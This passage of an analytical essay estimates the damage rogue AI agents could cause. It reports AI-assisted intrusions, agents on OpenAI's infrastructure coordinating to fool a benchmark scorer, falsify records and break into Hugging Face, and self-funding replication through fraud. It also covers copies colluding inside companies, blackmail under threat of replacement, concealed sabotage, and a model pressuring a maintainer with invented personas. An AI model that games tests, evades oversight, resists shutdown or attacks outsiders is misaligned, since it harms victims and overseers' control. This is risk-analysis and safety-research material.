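Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes several other groups that used its models between December 2025 and August 2026, and reports that none of these hacking operations involved its most capable models, Fable and Mythos. One suspected affiliate of ShinyHunters, a data theft and extortion group, went from a single stolen login token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Another collected login tokens for more than 40 companies in about 34 hours, and AI agents did nearly all of the work.

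Human-led attacks can be just as quick. CrowdStrike reports that one criminal group that deceives employees by telephone went from taking over an account to stealing data in under five minutes. *AI-assisted cloud intrusion achieves admin access in 8 minutes* (Brucato and Clark, 2026) describes an intruder with AI help who took not much longer to gain administrator rights. AI seems to have less effect on how fast an attack can be than on how many victims one operator can handle. Over about a month, one political activist tracked 42 targets and broke into at least 14 of them.

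Some groups also used their agents' ability to work continuously. A Chinese-speaking group had its agents search for flaws while its members were away, and one of its workflows found more than a dozen possible new flaws in network equipment in a month. A Russian espionage operation, which Anthropic links to the group behind the SolarWinds hack, used agents to rewrite its malware whenever a security product recognised it. Defenders used to gain time with each detection, because attackers had to rebuild their tools by hand.

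Speed did not always get the attackers what they wanted. One Russian-speaking criminal attacked about 30 AI companies in four days, hoping to reach an unreleased Claude model, but never reached it. Anthropic concludes that autonomy makes attacks cheaper and more numerous but does not determine how serious they are. In several of the worst break-ins, a person directed every step.

The Hugging Face attack in July 2026 is the best evidence of how fast agents work when nobody directs them. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions. *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, quoted on skybrian-links, dates them between 9 and 13 July, an average of one action every 22 seconds. But METR found that about 700 agents took part, averaging only about 25 recovered actions each, so the pace came more from the number of agents than from the speed of any one of them.

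OpenAI took at least a week after the first misbehaviour to realise that its own models were responsible, according to The Decoder. The agents could have carried out the attack at half the speed and still finished before then.

### What defenders gain from AI

Hugging Face uses a language model to sort through security alerts, and the model's analysis connected the signals that exposed the intrusion. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that its staff then used AI agents to go through the attackers' log, rebuild the timeline and work out which passwords and keys the attackers had touched. This took hours instead of the usual days. Monitoring software also runs around the clock, which removes much of the advantage of attacking at night.

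Defenders can't always use the best models, though. Noqta (2026) quotes Hugging Face's advice that organisations keep a capable model ready on their own computers, partly because a hosted model's safeguards may block it from handling attack data during an emergency. A rogue agent whose own safeguards have failed is not restricted in this way.

AI also needs records to analyse. Palo Alto Networks found that the evidence of an intrusion was often in the victim's logs but scattered across many tools. AI can help with that, but not when the logs are missing. Sophos found that cases with missing logs had doubled in a year, largely because some firewalls keep logs for only seven days by default, and a few for only 24 hours.

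Fixing flaws has become slower even as finding them has become easier. In Verizon's data, the median time for a full fix rose from 32 days to 43 in a year, and organisations had completely fixed only 26% of the flaws on a US government list of flaws that attackers are known to use, down from 38%. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* adds that the median organisation faced about 50% more critical flaws than the year before. Verizon's data predates the recent surge in AI-assisted searches for flaws, so AI did not cause the slowdown, but each new flaw that AI finds adds to the number waiting to be fixed. The maintainers of curl stopped paying rewards for reported flaws after a flood of worthless AI-written reports.

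The organisations with the least money will probably gain the least. Just Security's article names regional utilities, healthcare providers and the maintainers of open-source software, who already struggle to follow ordinary security advice. Even well-funded companies face a new difficulty, because their own AI agents set off alarms. CrowdStrike reports that activity by AI agents now produces 2.5 times as many leads for its investigators as activity by people. Investigators could mistake a rogue agent inside such a company for one of its many legitimate agents.

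### What the extra hours add to the estimates

Working around the clock raises the three estimates for a typical year by different amounts. In the table, the lower figures for the crew member and the state team apply if the agents run one operation at a time and spend 40% of it waiting. The higher figures apply if they fill that time with work on other victims.

| Case | Human hours | Around the clock |
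|---|---|---|
| One agent with an employee's access | $870,000 | $1.3 million |
| One agent doing a crew member's work | $1.6 million | $2.9 million to $6.7 million |
| 100 agents matching a state team | $85 million | $160 million to $360 million |

The employee's figure rises by only half because the agent's longer hours increase the $132,000 of theft but not the cost of investigating and repairing the damage. Even a 4.2-fold increase in theft is a generous estimate, since the agent has to conceal false payments among a limited number of real ones.

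Speed and tirelessness don't make the largest losses any larger. A logic bomb deletes files in minutes whoever planted it, and NotPetya spread by itself once Sandworm had released it. Speed could, however, raise the chance that an agent causes a loss of that size before somebody stops it. For the crew member, if the chance of a $310 million loss rose from 1 in 200 to 1 in 50, the expected damage per year would increase by about $4.7 million, almost as much as the most generous allowance for working day and night would add.

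## Does copying multiply the damage?

An agent that copied itself could become a hundred agents within a day. If each copy did about $1 million of damage a year, a hundred would do about $100 million. Crews of human criminals grow more slowly because they have to find, vet and train each recruit, who may turn out to be incompetent or a police informer. A copy starts with all the original's skills, and probably the same aims, because both run on the same trained model. It needs computing power but no pay.

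Running a copy may cost about as much as employing a person, though. The fastest attack on AISI's Zero Energy network used about $50 of computing in 5 hours 18 minutes. At that rate, an agent would cost about $19,000 for the 2,000 hours a person works in a year, or $83,000 for a year around the clock. Conti paid its staff about $22,000 a year. An agent may do more work in an hour than a person, but the bigger advantage of copying is that a group can double in size without waiting for recruits or trusting strangers.

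### How a population of agents might pay for itself

In 2024 METR described how rogue agents might multiply without human help. In its scenario, the agents have obtained their own model weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained model, and are running on servers no AI company controls. They earn money, perhaps by fraud, and spend it on hardware to run more copies, which earn more money. METR found no decisive barrier to this. It thought agents could use shell companies to get past sellers' identity checks, and could spread their hardware over many hidden sites so that the authorities would struggle to shut it all down.

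The loop only works if a copy earns more than it costs. Suppose each copy earns *y* dollars and costs *c* dollars to run in one round, meaning the time between paying for hardware and having new earnings to spend. If the agents spend everything on computing, a population that starts at *N*<sub>0</sub> copies will after *t* rounds have grown to

$$N(t)=N_0\left(\frac{y}{c}\right)^t$$

When a copy earns twice what it costs, ten copies become about 10,000 in ten rounds. When it earns less than it costs, the population shrinks. In METR's later test of money-making, Claude Opus 4.7 earned nothing in four runs, so a population of its copies would have died out at once. Newer models may do better, but the argument depends on *y*, and the population keeps doubling each round only if *y* stays the same as more copies start work.

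METR used business email compromise as its example of an income source, and estimated that agents with 5% of this market would earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

### What 5% of email fraud would buy

IC3, the FBI's complaint centre, recorded about $3 billion of losses to this fraud in 2025, and 5% of that is $150 million. The usual unit for what the money would buy is the H100, an Nvidia chip that many AI data centres use. In mid-October 2026 customers were paying $2.74 an hour to rent one, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). A year has 8,760 hours, so at the lower price the agents could afford

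$$\frac{\$150{,}000{,}000}{8{,}760\times\$2.74}\approx 6{,}250\ \text{GPU-years}$$

A GPU-year is one such chip running for a whole year. At the advertised price the same income would buy about 4,850.

METR's figure is larger than $150 million by about as much as one would expect, since it covers a worldwide market and the FBI's records come mostly from the United States. Scaling $150 million up to the world by Lukosiute and colleagues' factor of 3.8 gives $570 million, before accounting for victims who never file a complaint.

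| Income per year | GPU-years at $2.74 an hour | GPU-years at $3.53 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| $150 million (5% of losses the FBI recorded) | 6,250 | 4,850 |
| $570 million (5% of a scaled-up world market) | 23,700 | 18,400 |

METR's researchers disagreed about whether rogue agents would reach the equivalent of 10,000 H100s. Renting that many for a year would now cost between $240 million and $310 million, or 8% to 10% of the email fraud losses the FBI recorded. The agents could therefore rent fewer than 10,000 on the FBI's figures and well over 10,000 on the worldwide ones. Both results assume that the agents keep every dollar their victims lose. If banks froze or launderers took half the money, the agents could rent only half as many chips.

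The number of agents can differ from the number of chips. The largest open-weight models take up hundreds of gigabytes and an H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a single copy of such a model can fill an eight-chip server. But one server can run several agents at once. If each server ran ten, which is only a guess, 6,250 chips would run about 7,800 agents.

The 7,800 agents in this example can't each do $1 million of damage a year, which would total $7.8 billion. They take $150 million between them, or about $19,000 each, and victims of email fraud lose roughly what the criminals gain. For the damage to reach $7.8 billion, the email fraud market would have to be more than twice as large as the FBI's total, even if agents had replaced every human criminal. Some of the $150 million might also be money that human fraudsters would otherwise have stolen, so the agents might add less than $150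 million to existing damage.

### Where growth would stop

The FBI received 24,768 complaints about this fraud in 2025, so a 5% share would mean about 1,240 successful frauds a year, or more than three a day. The agents could double that share only four times, to 80%, and the entire $3 billion market would pay for about 125,000 GPU-years. Cheap labour could enlarge the market somewhat, because agents might profit from frauds too small to be worth a person's time. But companies also check payments more carefully when they hear of more frauds.

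Ransomware crews have found that more attacks don't bring in proportionately more money. For a population of agents, a fall in income per attack lowers *y*, and growth stops once an additional copy earns no more than it costs. The population may be large by then, but its newest copies add little profit. In ransomware, though, even a copy that barely covers its costs could do damage worth several times those costs.

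The supply of hardware is a second limit, and it has tightened. The price of a one-year H100 contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 by March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*. Chips for immediate rental sold out, so for a time even customers with money could not get them. By late November the newer B200 chip cost $9.52 an hour, up 4.7% in a week, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). H100 prices also rose that week. Rogue agents would bid against AI companies that have good credit and long-standing suppliers. The longer contracts usually require the customer to pay a quarter in advance.

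Still, the shortage has not made computing more expensive than it was when METR made its argument. The H100 price in SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* averaged $3.91 an hour in the last quarter of 2024 and has since fallen as low as $2.79. At $3.91, $150 million would have bought only about 4,400 GPU-years. Agents could hijack other people's cloud accounts instead of renting GPUs, though the owners would notice when the bill arrived.

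A large operation is also hard to hide. Ten thousand H100s draw about seven megawatts for the chips alone, as much as several thousand homes. Agents that rented the chips instead of installing them would have to spread their orders across providers. An equal split among the 34 providers in the October sample of advertised prices would mean renting nearly 300 chips from each. The fraud that paid for the operation would leave well over a thousand victims a year, each with a record of where the money went. The agents could survive the loss of some sites and accounts, but replacing them would use income that could have paid for growth.

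These limits on agents that have to support themselves don't apply to agents that a company is already running at its own expense. Those could be far more numerous than any population that supported itself through fraud.

### An insider's access with an outsider's numbers

Buck Shlegeris, who heads Redwood Research, a group that studies how to keep untrustworthy AI systems under control, begins by distinguishing a company's users from its staff. Facebook has an enormous number of users but lets each of them do only a few things. Nothing a user types into a post should ever reveal another person's private messages, and software can enforce that rule without anyone watching. Facebook's engineers could do much more harm because they need broad access for their jobs. But there are far fewer of them, so people can review their work, and an engineer caught attacking the system does not get many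 more tries.

AI agents inside a company could combine an insider's access with the numbers of a large criminal attack. They may need an engineer's access to do an engineer's work, and there could be as many of them as there are users. None of the human records covers this combination. The insider cases mostly involve one person with broad access, while criminals who attack in large numbers usually start with no access.

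Shlegeris is not certain that agents will need such broad access. People who run corporate computer systems have objected that companies already divide permissions among their staff, and could divide them more finely among agents, which can ask for approval a thousand times a day without it being a burden. On this view, a company could get most of the benefit from agents while giving them a small part of the access. The counterargument is that narrow permissions slow the work down, so a company that wants agents to finish whole projects has a reason to grant broader ones.

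Dividing permissions also protects a company less if the same model fills every role. At Barings, Nick Leeson both traded and settled his own trades. A bank that gave those two jobs to separate agents would still have no independent check on the trades if the agents were copies that worked together.

Even so, a hundred disloyal copies in one company would not do a hundred times the damage of one, because the company would not pay for a hundred separate investigations and cannot lose more money than it has. The earlier estimate for an agent with an employee's access was $132,000 of theft plus $742,000 for the company's response. If a hundred copies each stole that much and the company paid for one response at the same cost, the total would be about $14 million, compared with $87 million for a hundred separate incidents. Responding to a hundred copies would surely cost more than responding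 to one, so the total would be higher than $14 million.

### Disloyal one at a time or all at once

Human insiders rarely act together. Redwood Research's *What's worse, spies or schemers?* compares spies on an AI company's staff with "schemers", AI systems that secretly work against the company. According to the paper, it is very unlikely that even 10% of employees are spies, so a randomly chosen colleague checking a spy's work will probably be loyal. It is much less safe to assume that a second copy of a scheming model will be loyal, because a model that schemes in one job may well scheme in another.

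Suppose a company has 100 employees who each have a 1% chance of being disloyal, independently of the others. On average one of them is disloyal, and the chance that any two given employees are both disloyal is 1 in 10,000. Now suppose the company instead runs 100 copies of a model that has a 1% chance of being disloyal, and that the copies are either all loyal or all disloyal. The average is still one disloyal worker, but there is a 99% chance that none are disloyal and a 1% chance that all 100 are, including every agent that was supposed to check the others.

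Copying can therefore make the worst case far worse without changing the expected number of rogue workers. Real copies would fall somewhere between the two examples, because the same model behaves differently in different situations. They would also lack some advantages of human spies, who, as Redwood Research points out, can meet after work, plan in private and tamper with equipment by hand. But scheming AIs would probably take many more actions in total, so they would have more ordinary work in which to hide a few harmful steps.

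The similarity between copies also makes them vulnerable once one is caught. Aldrich Ames's arrest in 1994 did not expose Robert Hanssen, who was still spying for Moscow in 2001. A captured spy can refuse to talk, but an AI company that catches one copy can run the model repeatedly to see when it misbehaves, and what it learns applies to all the others. The company can also withdraw the model everywhere at once. OpenAI shut down the research model that supplied most of the Hugging Face attackers, which was roughly like arresting most of a gang at once. A shutdown only works on servers the company controls, so copies that had escaped would keep running.

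### What 1,200 agents did in July 2026

The Hugging Face attack is the only well-documented case of many agents organising themselves against a target nobody had given them. The fullest account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 95% of the attackers were copies of a research model that OpenAI had never meant to release, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had given each agent an exercise from ExploitGym, a hacking test. The test's designers estimate that 30% to 40% of the exercises can't be solved by the required method.

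Agents had been leaving one another messages in a shared software store since June. On 4 July they used the store so heavily that it broke down, which started a security investigation. OpenAI paused some of its tests and replaced the store on 6 July, which erased the messages. It began launching agents again the next day, and by the evening of 8 July the new agents had found ways to communicate through the replacement. The size of the operation exposed it, as one would expect, but OpenAI's response delayed it for only a few days.

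The main message board began when one agent, having decided its exercise was impossible, asked whether anyone had an idea. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files. Agents often understood notes that were too short for an outsider to understand, perhaps because the agents were copies of the same model working on similar problems.

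Within hours the agents worked out how to produce the correct answer to any exercise. They didn't submit the answers, because they had read the paper describing the test and believed that an automated scorer would check how they had found them. This belief spread among hundreds of copies as readily as their discoveries did, and they spent days looking for a way to fool the scorer. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had not switched on any such check, and the agents could have had full marks straight away.

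On the second day, the agents began to divide up the work. An agent with a large amount of computing left for its exercise took over the notes of the agent that had started the board and began to assign tasks. While it was active, it sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board, and the agents that accepted them often passed parts on to others. Of 30 agents that the investigators picked at random, nine had at some point received work traceable to this coordinator. Some groups tried to swap the exercises for easier ones, others tried to falsify the record of what they had done, and others studied the scorer. A few maintained tools that everyone used.

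The agents also invented rules for working together. A piece of shared equipment had an "owner", and others could call for a "hold" or a "veto" before anyone changed it. Once, something the team needed was missing and an owner had stopped answering. Another agent looked up what the group had done before, announced a countdown, heard no objection and put in a backup. The owner later came back and thanked it. The rules worked less well when an agent allowed only about 40 seconds for vetoes before going ahead with a risky plan. After another agent accidentally posted under the wrong name and set off an unwanted reaction, at least 19 agents adopted cryptographic signatures to prove who they were.

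Some experiments required an agent willing to fail its own exercise. The coordinator appointed recruiters to find volunteers, usually agents with little budget left. One volunteer tried something that might crash its own system and was never heard from again, and the others warned everybody not to repeat the test. Another agreed to an experiment, then tried to postpone it. A fellow agent pressed it to keep its word, arguing that it had little left to lose and that the result would help hundreds. The volunteer seems to have run the experiment, though the investigators did not confirm this.

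The attack on Hugging Face grew out of the search for information about the scorer. On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face logins exposed on the internet. Early the next morning the same agent found a way to read data it should not have been able to reach, and hundreds of others stopped what they were doing to join in. That afternoon another agent became able to run its own programs on Hugging Face's servers, and it became one of several that directed the rest to different parts of the network. About 700 agents took part, including more than 90% of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began. The agents got into several private databases and code repositories.

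No agent warned a human. In about 1,300 records of agents' work, the investigators found between three and six that even considered it.

The attack lost most of its force at around 01:30 on 12 July, when a large share of the agents stopped running at once. They included all 11 that the investigators ranked as the most important coordinators. METR doesn't know why they stopped, but suspects that some outside process ended their runs. On 13 July, Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents. By then, the agents had not found a general way to fool the scorer.

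Three investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, reconstructed this in six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI set the dates they could cover, agreed on the questions with them, and could remove confidential details from the report. The investigators had most of the relevant material, including a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board, but no access to the research model. About 7% of the records contained entries that the agents had falsified. All the known falsifications were small, obvious tests.

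The larger problem is that the three investigators had far too much material to read, so they relied on AI agents to analyse it. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. The analysing agents made mistakes, tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about, and may have made the attackers look better organised than they were. The totals and the timeline are probably sound, since the investigators could trace messages to the agents that sent them, but the stories about individual attackers deserve more caution.

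### Seven hundred agents and one victim

The attackers far outnumbered the 81 people on Conti's staff list, and they organised themselves in days, whereas Conti had taken years. They did this without the wages and ransom shares that Conti had to pay, and they shared their discoveries with one another freely. The investigators saw only a few cases of agents trading favours, and didn't notice any agent using the others' work while withholding its own.

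The agents still had some of Conti's weaknesses. They duplicated one another's work, overwrote shared files and quarrelled about it. Like Conti, they seem to have depended on a few coordinators, but many other agents stopped at the same moment as the coordinators, so it is hard to tell which loss mattered more. Their job was also easier than a criminal crew's, because OpenAI was paying for their computing and they never had to negotiate with a victim or launder a payment. The attack is therefore good evidence that copies can organise a break-in, but almost none that they could run a criminal business.

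This case also shows why the number of agents shouldn't be given too much weight. In the formula for attack time, doubling the number of agents halves the time only if they can split the work evenly. Between the first real breakthrough on 11 July and the sudden stop, 700 agents could have supplied at most about 14,600 hours of work, more than the 10,000-hour minimum for a state-scale operation. But one agent had found both the logins and the first way in. The others contributed by spreading its discovery within hours and then searching the network in parallel.

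Having many agents does help with the search for a breakthrough. If each has a 1% chance of finding a way in, there is a 95% chance that at least one of 300 independent agents will succeed. But copies are not fully independent. They tend to have the same ideas and blind spots, as in the case of the imaginary scorer, so 300 copies may do no better than a much smaller group of different hackers.

The investigation did not cover how much damage the attack did to Hugging Face, but the loss could not have grown in proportion to the number of attackers, because they all had the same victim. Conti used a much smaller workforce to attack at least 700 companies. If 700 agents each chose their own victims and did $1.6 million of damage a year, the amount estimated for one crew member, the total would be about $1.1 billion a year. That assumes there are enough victims, and that each copy can do alone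 the parts of the work that the July agents never had to attempt.

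## Would an agent be held back by what holds human attackers back?

Human attackers had reasons to hold back. Bank employees stole slowly so that nobody would notice, and ransomware crews wanted their victims to survive long enough to pay. If a rogue agent lacks such reasons, past losses understate the damage it could do. But an agent has weaknesses that human attackers don't, such as running on hardware that somebody else can switch off.

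Some restraints mainly stop people from attacking at all. They make little difference to conditional damage, which is the damage an agent would do given that it has already gone rogue. The restraints that matter here are those that limit the harm once an attack is under way.

### Fear of prison

The chance of getting caught deters people more than the length of the prison sentence does, as the criminologist Daniel Nagin concluded in a 2013 review. The same seems to hold online. Ben Collier and colleagues at Cambridge University studied services, popular with teenagers, that take websites offline for a small fee. For about six months from December 2017, Britain's National Crime Agency ran search adverts warning people who looked for these services that using them was a crime. Attacks on British targets stopped growing while attacks on American ones kept rising. News of prison sentences had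 much less effect.

Fear can also shorten an attack. In a 2014 study, David Maimon and colleagues let intruders break into decoy computers at an American university, some of which displayed a legal warning. The warning shortened intruders' stays on average, though it didn't make them leave at once.

An agent can't go to prison. Martin and Mercer note that it is unclear whether an AI system could be held accountable in any meaningful sense, and that there is no agreement on who should be held accountable instead. When they discuss deterrence against AI insiders, they mean deterring outsiders who might plant or manipulate one.

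Prison also gives the authorities leverage over someone who has already done harm. In 2008 Terry Childs, who ran San Francisco's city computer network, refused to give his managers the passwords. The police arrested him, and after about a week in jail he gave the passwords to the mayor. An agent that had locked a city out of its network would not have jail as a reason to restore access.

An agent that didn't fear discovery might differ from human thieves more in how it steals than in how much. The bank employees in CERT's study stole a little each month for years. Such an agent could try to transfer the whole sum in a day, but large transfers are easy to notice, and banks can sometimes freeze them. Nobody can freeze a deletion in the same way, so a lack of fear increases the danger of sabotage more than the danger of theft.

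### Promises to spare hospitals

Loyalty and conscience also work mainly by keeping people from starting an attack. AI developers try to produce a similar effect by training models to refuse harmful actions. In a rogue agent, that training has failed in at least one respect, but the agent might still refuse some harmful actions, just as some criminals refuse to attack certain victims.

In March 2020, as Covid-19 spread, the ransomware groups Maze and DoppelPaymer told the news site BleepingComputer that they would spare medical organisations. Within days Maze published files from a London company that tests medicines, which it had attacked shortly before making the promise. In September DoppelPaymer's software shut down systems at Düsseldorf University Hospital. The attackers had addressed the ransom note to the university, and they handed over the key to unlock the files when police told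 them they had hit a hospital. An ambulance had by then taken a seriously ill woman to another city, where she died. Prosecutors later concluded that they could not show the delay had killed her.

Other groups relented too late to prevent most of the harm. Conti gave Ireland's health service a free decryption key about a week after its 2021 attack, but it still threatened to publish patients' data, and the recovery took months. LockBit took nearly two weeks to apologise for a December 2022 attack on a Toronto children's hospital and say it had expelled the affiliate responsible.

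Such rules do seem to prevent some attacks. After the FBI disrupted ALPHV/BlackCat in December 2023, the group's administrator withdrew its promise and told affiliates that they could now attack hospitals. An affiliate attacked Change Healthcare two months later, and within a week US agencies reported that health care was the most common sector among the nearly 70 victims the group had listed since December. Police pressure helped to remove a rule that had evidently kept some affiliates away from hospitals.

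These promises affected who the victims were much more than how much each victim lost. An agent without these scruples would therefore raise the average loss mainly by attacking organisations that some crews avoid.

### Payment and retaliation

A ransomware crew that wants to be paid has to convince victims that paying will get their files back. Coveware reported that 98% of the companies that paid in the last quarter of 2019 received a working decryption tool. An agent that only wanted to stop a company from operating would have no reason to keep the decryption key.

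This makes less difference than it might seem, because only 28% of victims paid in 2025. The rest had to recover without a key. Suppose a key halves a paying victim's losses. If nobody could obtain one, the average loss across all victims would rise by only about 16%:

$$\frac{1}{0.72+0.28\times 0.5}\approx 1.16$$

An agent's freedom to ignore whether a victim can pay probably matters more. It could attack a small supplier that has no money but that hundreds of other organisations depend on.

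States hold back for different reasons. *The New York Times* reported that US officials planned a cyberattack on Iraq's banking system before the 2003 invasion but dropped it because they feared the damage would spread to banks in the Middle East, Europe and the United States. Jacquelyn Schneider analysed war games held at the US Naval War College between 2011 and 2016, and found that players, fearing escalation, usually held off from cyberattacks until after they had begun using conventional weapons.

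An agent has no cities or economy for an enemy to strike. Removing the fear of retaliation could change the estimate for a state-sized group more than anything else in this section, because groups such as Volt Typhoon kept access to infrastructure for years without breaking anything. The estimated damage from 100 agents in a typical year was $85 million. If they also had a 1 in 12 chance of causing a $10 billion loss, the expected damage would be over $900 million. The 1 in 12 is an illustration, since nobody knows how often state hackers would have destroyed something if they hadn't feared retaliation.

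Retaliation could also hit the wrong target. The US government took seven months to formally blame North Korea for WannaCry. If an agent's attack looked like the work of a rival state, a government in a hurry might wrongly strike back at that state. None of the loss figures in the human records include a mistake like that.

### No body, no bank account and borrowed hardware

An agent without a body can't take backup tapes out of a safe. The logic bomb at Omega Engineering did so much harm because the backup tapes for the programs it deleted had also disappeared. A company that keeps an offline copy of its data in a locked room can recover from anything an agent deletes, unless the agent persuades an employee to connect that copy to a network.

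Agents also have no legal identity. This makes it hard to open a bank account or rent an office, though many online services check identity much less strictly. In September 2026, Anthropic described how its model Claude Mythos 5 ran into such checks during a hacking exercise that someone had mistakenly connected to the internet. To publish a malicious package on PyPI, the public library from which programmers install most Python software, the agent needed an email address, which required a phone number. It looked for cryptocurrency and payment logins to buy a number, but failed. It then found a free email service that PyPI had not blocked. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the agent used a login leaked from one of them to get into a security company's database.

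Moving stolen money is harder than opening an email account, because banks require proof of identity. Human criminals often use money mules, people who let others pass money through their accounts. Europol and its partners identified 10,759 of them in a 2023 operation, along with 474 recruiters. Recruiters often find mules through social media and job adverts, so an agent could recruit them without meeting anyone. In an early test, GPT-4 persuaded a worker on an odd-jobs website to solve a captcha, a puzzle meant to keep out automated programs, by claiming to have poor eyesight. But the police can find these helpers, and the helpers might keep the money.

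The most serious weakness of an agent that needs to keep running is its dependence on hardware. When the UK AI Security Institute discovered that agents in one of its tests were attacking outsiders, it stopped them all within an hour. An agent could try to avoid this by copying itself elsewhere. Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, suggest that it could also split one model across machines in many places, with spare copies of each part. Defenders might then never be sure they had removed it all. Dubber and Lazar argue that the large transfers this requires wouldn't necessarily give the agent away, citing several data thefts in which hundreds of gigabytes left company networks without anyone noticing in time.

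Dubber and Lazar acknowledge that splitting a model up makes it slow. A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token has to pass through every part of the model in turn. If *k* parts sit on different machines and each transfer takes *ℓ* seconds, the delay for *n* tokens is

$$t=n\,k\,\ell$$

If a model is split into ten parts across different machines and each transfer takes 0.05 seconds, generating 2,000 tokens takes about 17 minutes. A single server producing 50 tokens a second would need 40 seconds. An agent that split itself up this way to survive would lose much of the speed that made it dangerous, though this would matter little if it spent most of its time waiting. Dubber and Lazar expect engineering work to reduce the problem within a few years.

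An agent inside a company has none of these difficulties while it stays there, because the company supplies the hardware, the identity and the bank account. The difficulties therefore lower the estimate for an agent doing a cybercrime group's work far more than the estimate for an agent with an employee's access.

### Models in simulated companies

If an agent doesn't share human restraints, the damage it does depends on what it is trying to do. Anthropic's June 2025 study *Agentic Misalignment* tested this by giving 16 models from several developers control of email accounts at invented companies. In one scenario, a model learned from the emails that an executive planned to replace it that afternoon and was having an affair. The experimenters had deliberately left the model few ways to stop him other than blackmail.

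Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. Without a threat of replacement or a conflict of goals, the models did not use blackmail. Threatening to shut an agent down may therefore provoke the behaviour it is meant to deter. Telling Claude Opus 4 not to do such things reduced its blackmail rate only to 37%.

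Claude Opus 4 also behaved better when it thought someone was testing it. In one version of the experiment, it blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs where it said the situation was real, but in less than 7% of the runs where it said it was being tested. This looks a little like deterrence, though training could produce the same behavior without anything like fear.

Anthropic has since reported that no Claude model from Haiku 4.5 (October 2025) onwards has blackmailed anyone in this test. The scenario has been public since 2025, so newer models may recognise it, which weakens this evidence. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) used a more realistic setting, in which models worked as programmers at an AI company and could not reliably tell the test records from those of real use. Some scenarios included a threat of replacement. The tests found no confirmed case of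 sabotage by any of the four models.

In later tests, AISI put newer Claude models into projects where earlier steps had begun to undermine the research. Mythos Preview continued the sabotage in 7% of runs, and in 65% of those its private reasoning mentioned sabotage while it presented the work as harmless. The corresponding figure for two older models was 5% to 8%. This behavior is rarer than the blackmail of 2025 but harder to detect.

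### The attack on a software maintainer

In July 2026, AISI had its own incident while testing seven models on hacking exercises in simulated networks, according to its *Incident Report*. It had deliberately left internet access on and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took action against real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of these to Claude Mythos 5, out of the 43 runs it took part in.

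In the worst run, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers and invented several people to pressure one maintainer into approving the change. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier messages to look harmless. It also left public notes offering to work with other agents on the same exercise, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind.

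The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. The attacks took place between 25 and 28 July, and AISI noticed them only when its security staff saw data leaving through an anonymity network. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe the exercise had no permitted solution. In others, it attacked outsiders even though it had everything it needed to solve the exercise properly.

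Mythos 5 had described the people it attacked as "personas" belonging to the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues tested whether this mistake explained the attack in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (2026). Software regularly condenses a model's earlier work into a summary during long tasks. The investigators took the summary from just before the agent submitted the malicious code, added evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise, and let the model continue. A simulator supplied the internet's replies, so nobody was at risk. The investigators also asked the model separately whether the attack was allowed and whether it would harm anyone.

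After about four such edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise, but it kept attacking at the same rate. With 16 edits, it attacked in every run the investigators observed. When they also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

The explicit order therefore stopped 88% of the attacks, while evidence of a human victim had stopped none. Operators would normally put such an order in the task instructions rather than in a summary, and a model might obey it more reliably there. The result suggests that a company using agents is much safer stating the limits than expecting an agent to infer them from the harm it would do.

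Järviniemi and colleagues suspect "motivated reasoning", in which a model reaches whatever conclusion lets it continue its task. For example, Mythos 5 decided that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, which many human programmers also use. The investigators listed 15 kinds of faulty argument that models gave for their answers, all supporting the conclusion that the maintainer was not real.

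They then tried eight models on 100 invented hacking exercises, to find out how often each would attack an outsider.

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason it gave when it held back |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Not allowed, or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Not allowed, or harmful |
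| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Not allowed, or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Not allowed, or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Not allowed, or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 never delivered an attack, mostly because it expected the attack to fail. A more capable model with the same disposition might have gone ahead, so not attacking in such a test doesn't always mean that a model has anything like a conscience.

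The low rates for the newest Claude models are hard to interpret because these models suspected much more often that the exercise was a test of their conduct. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that the results it was getting were fabricated, so its 32% rate may not reflect what it would do on the real internet. In Anthropic's own recreation of the PyPI incident, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with roughly 80% for Mythos 5. Before taking those actions, the two newer models always stated, correctly, that the environment was simulated. The exercise had no permitted solution, which may be why they did much worse than in AISI's tests.

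### Misdirected rather than hostile

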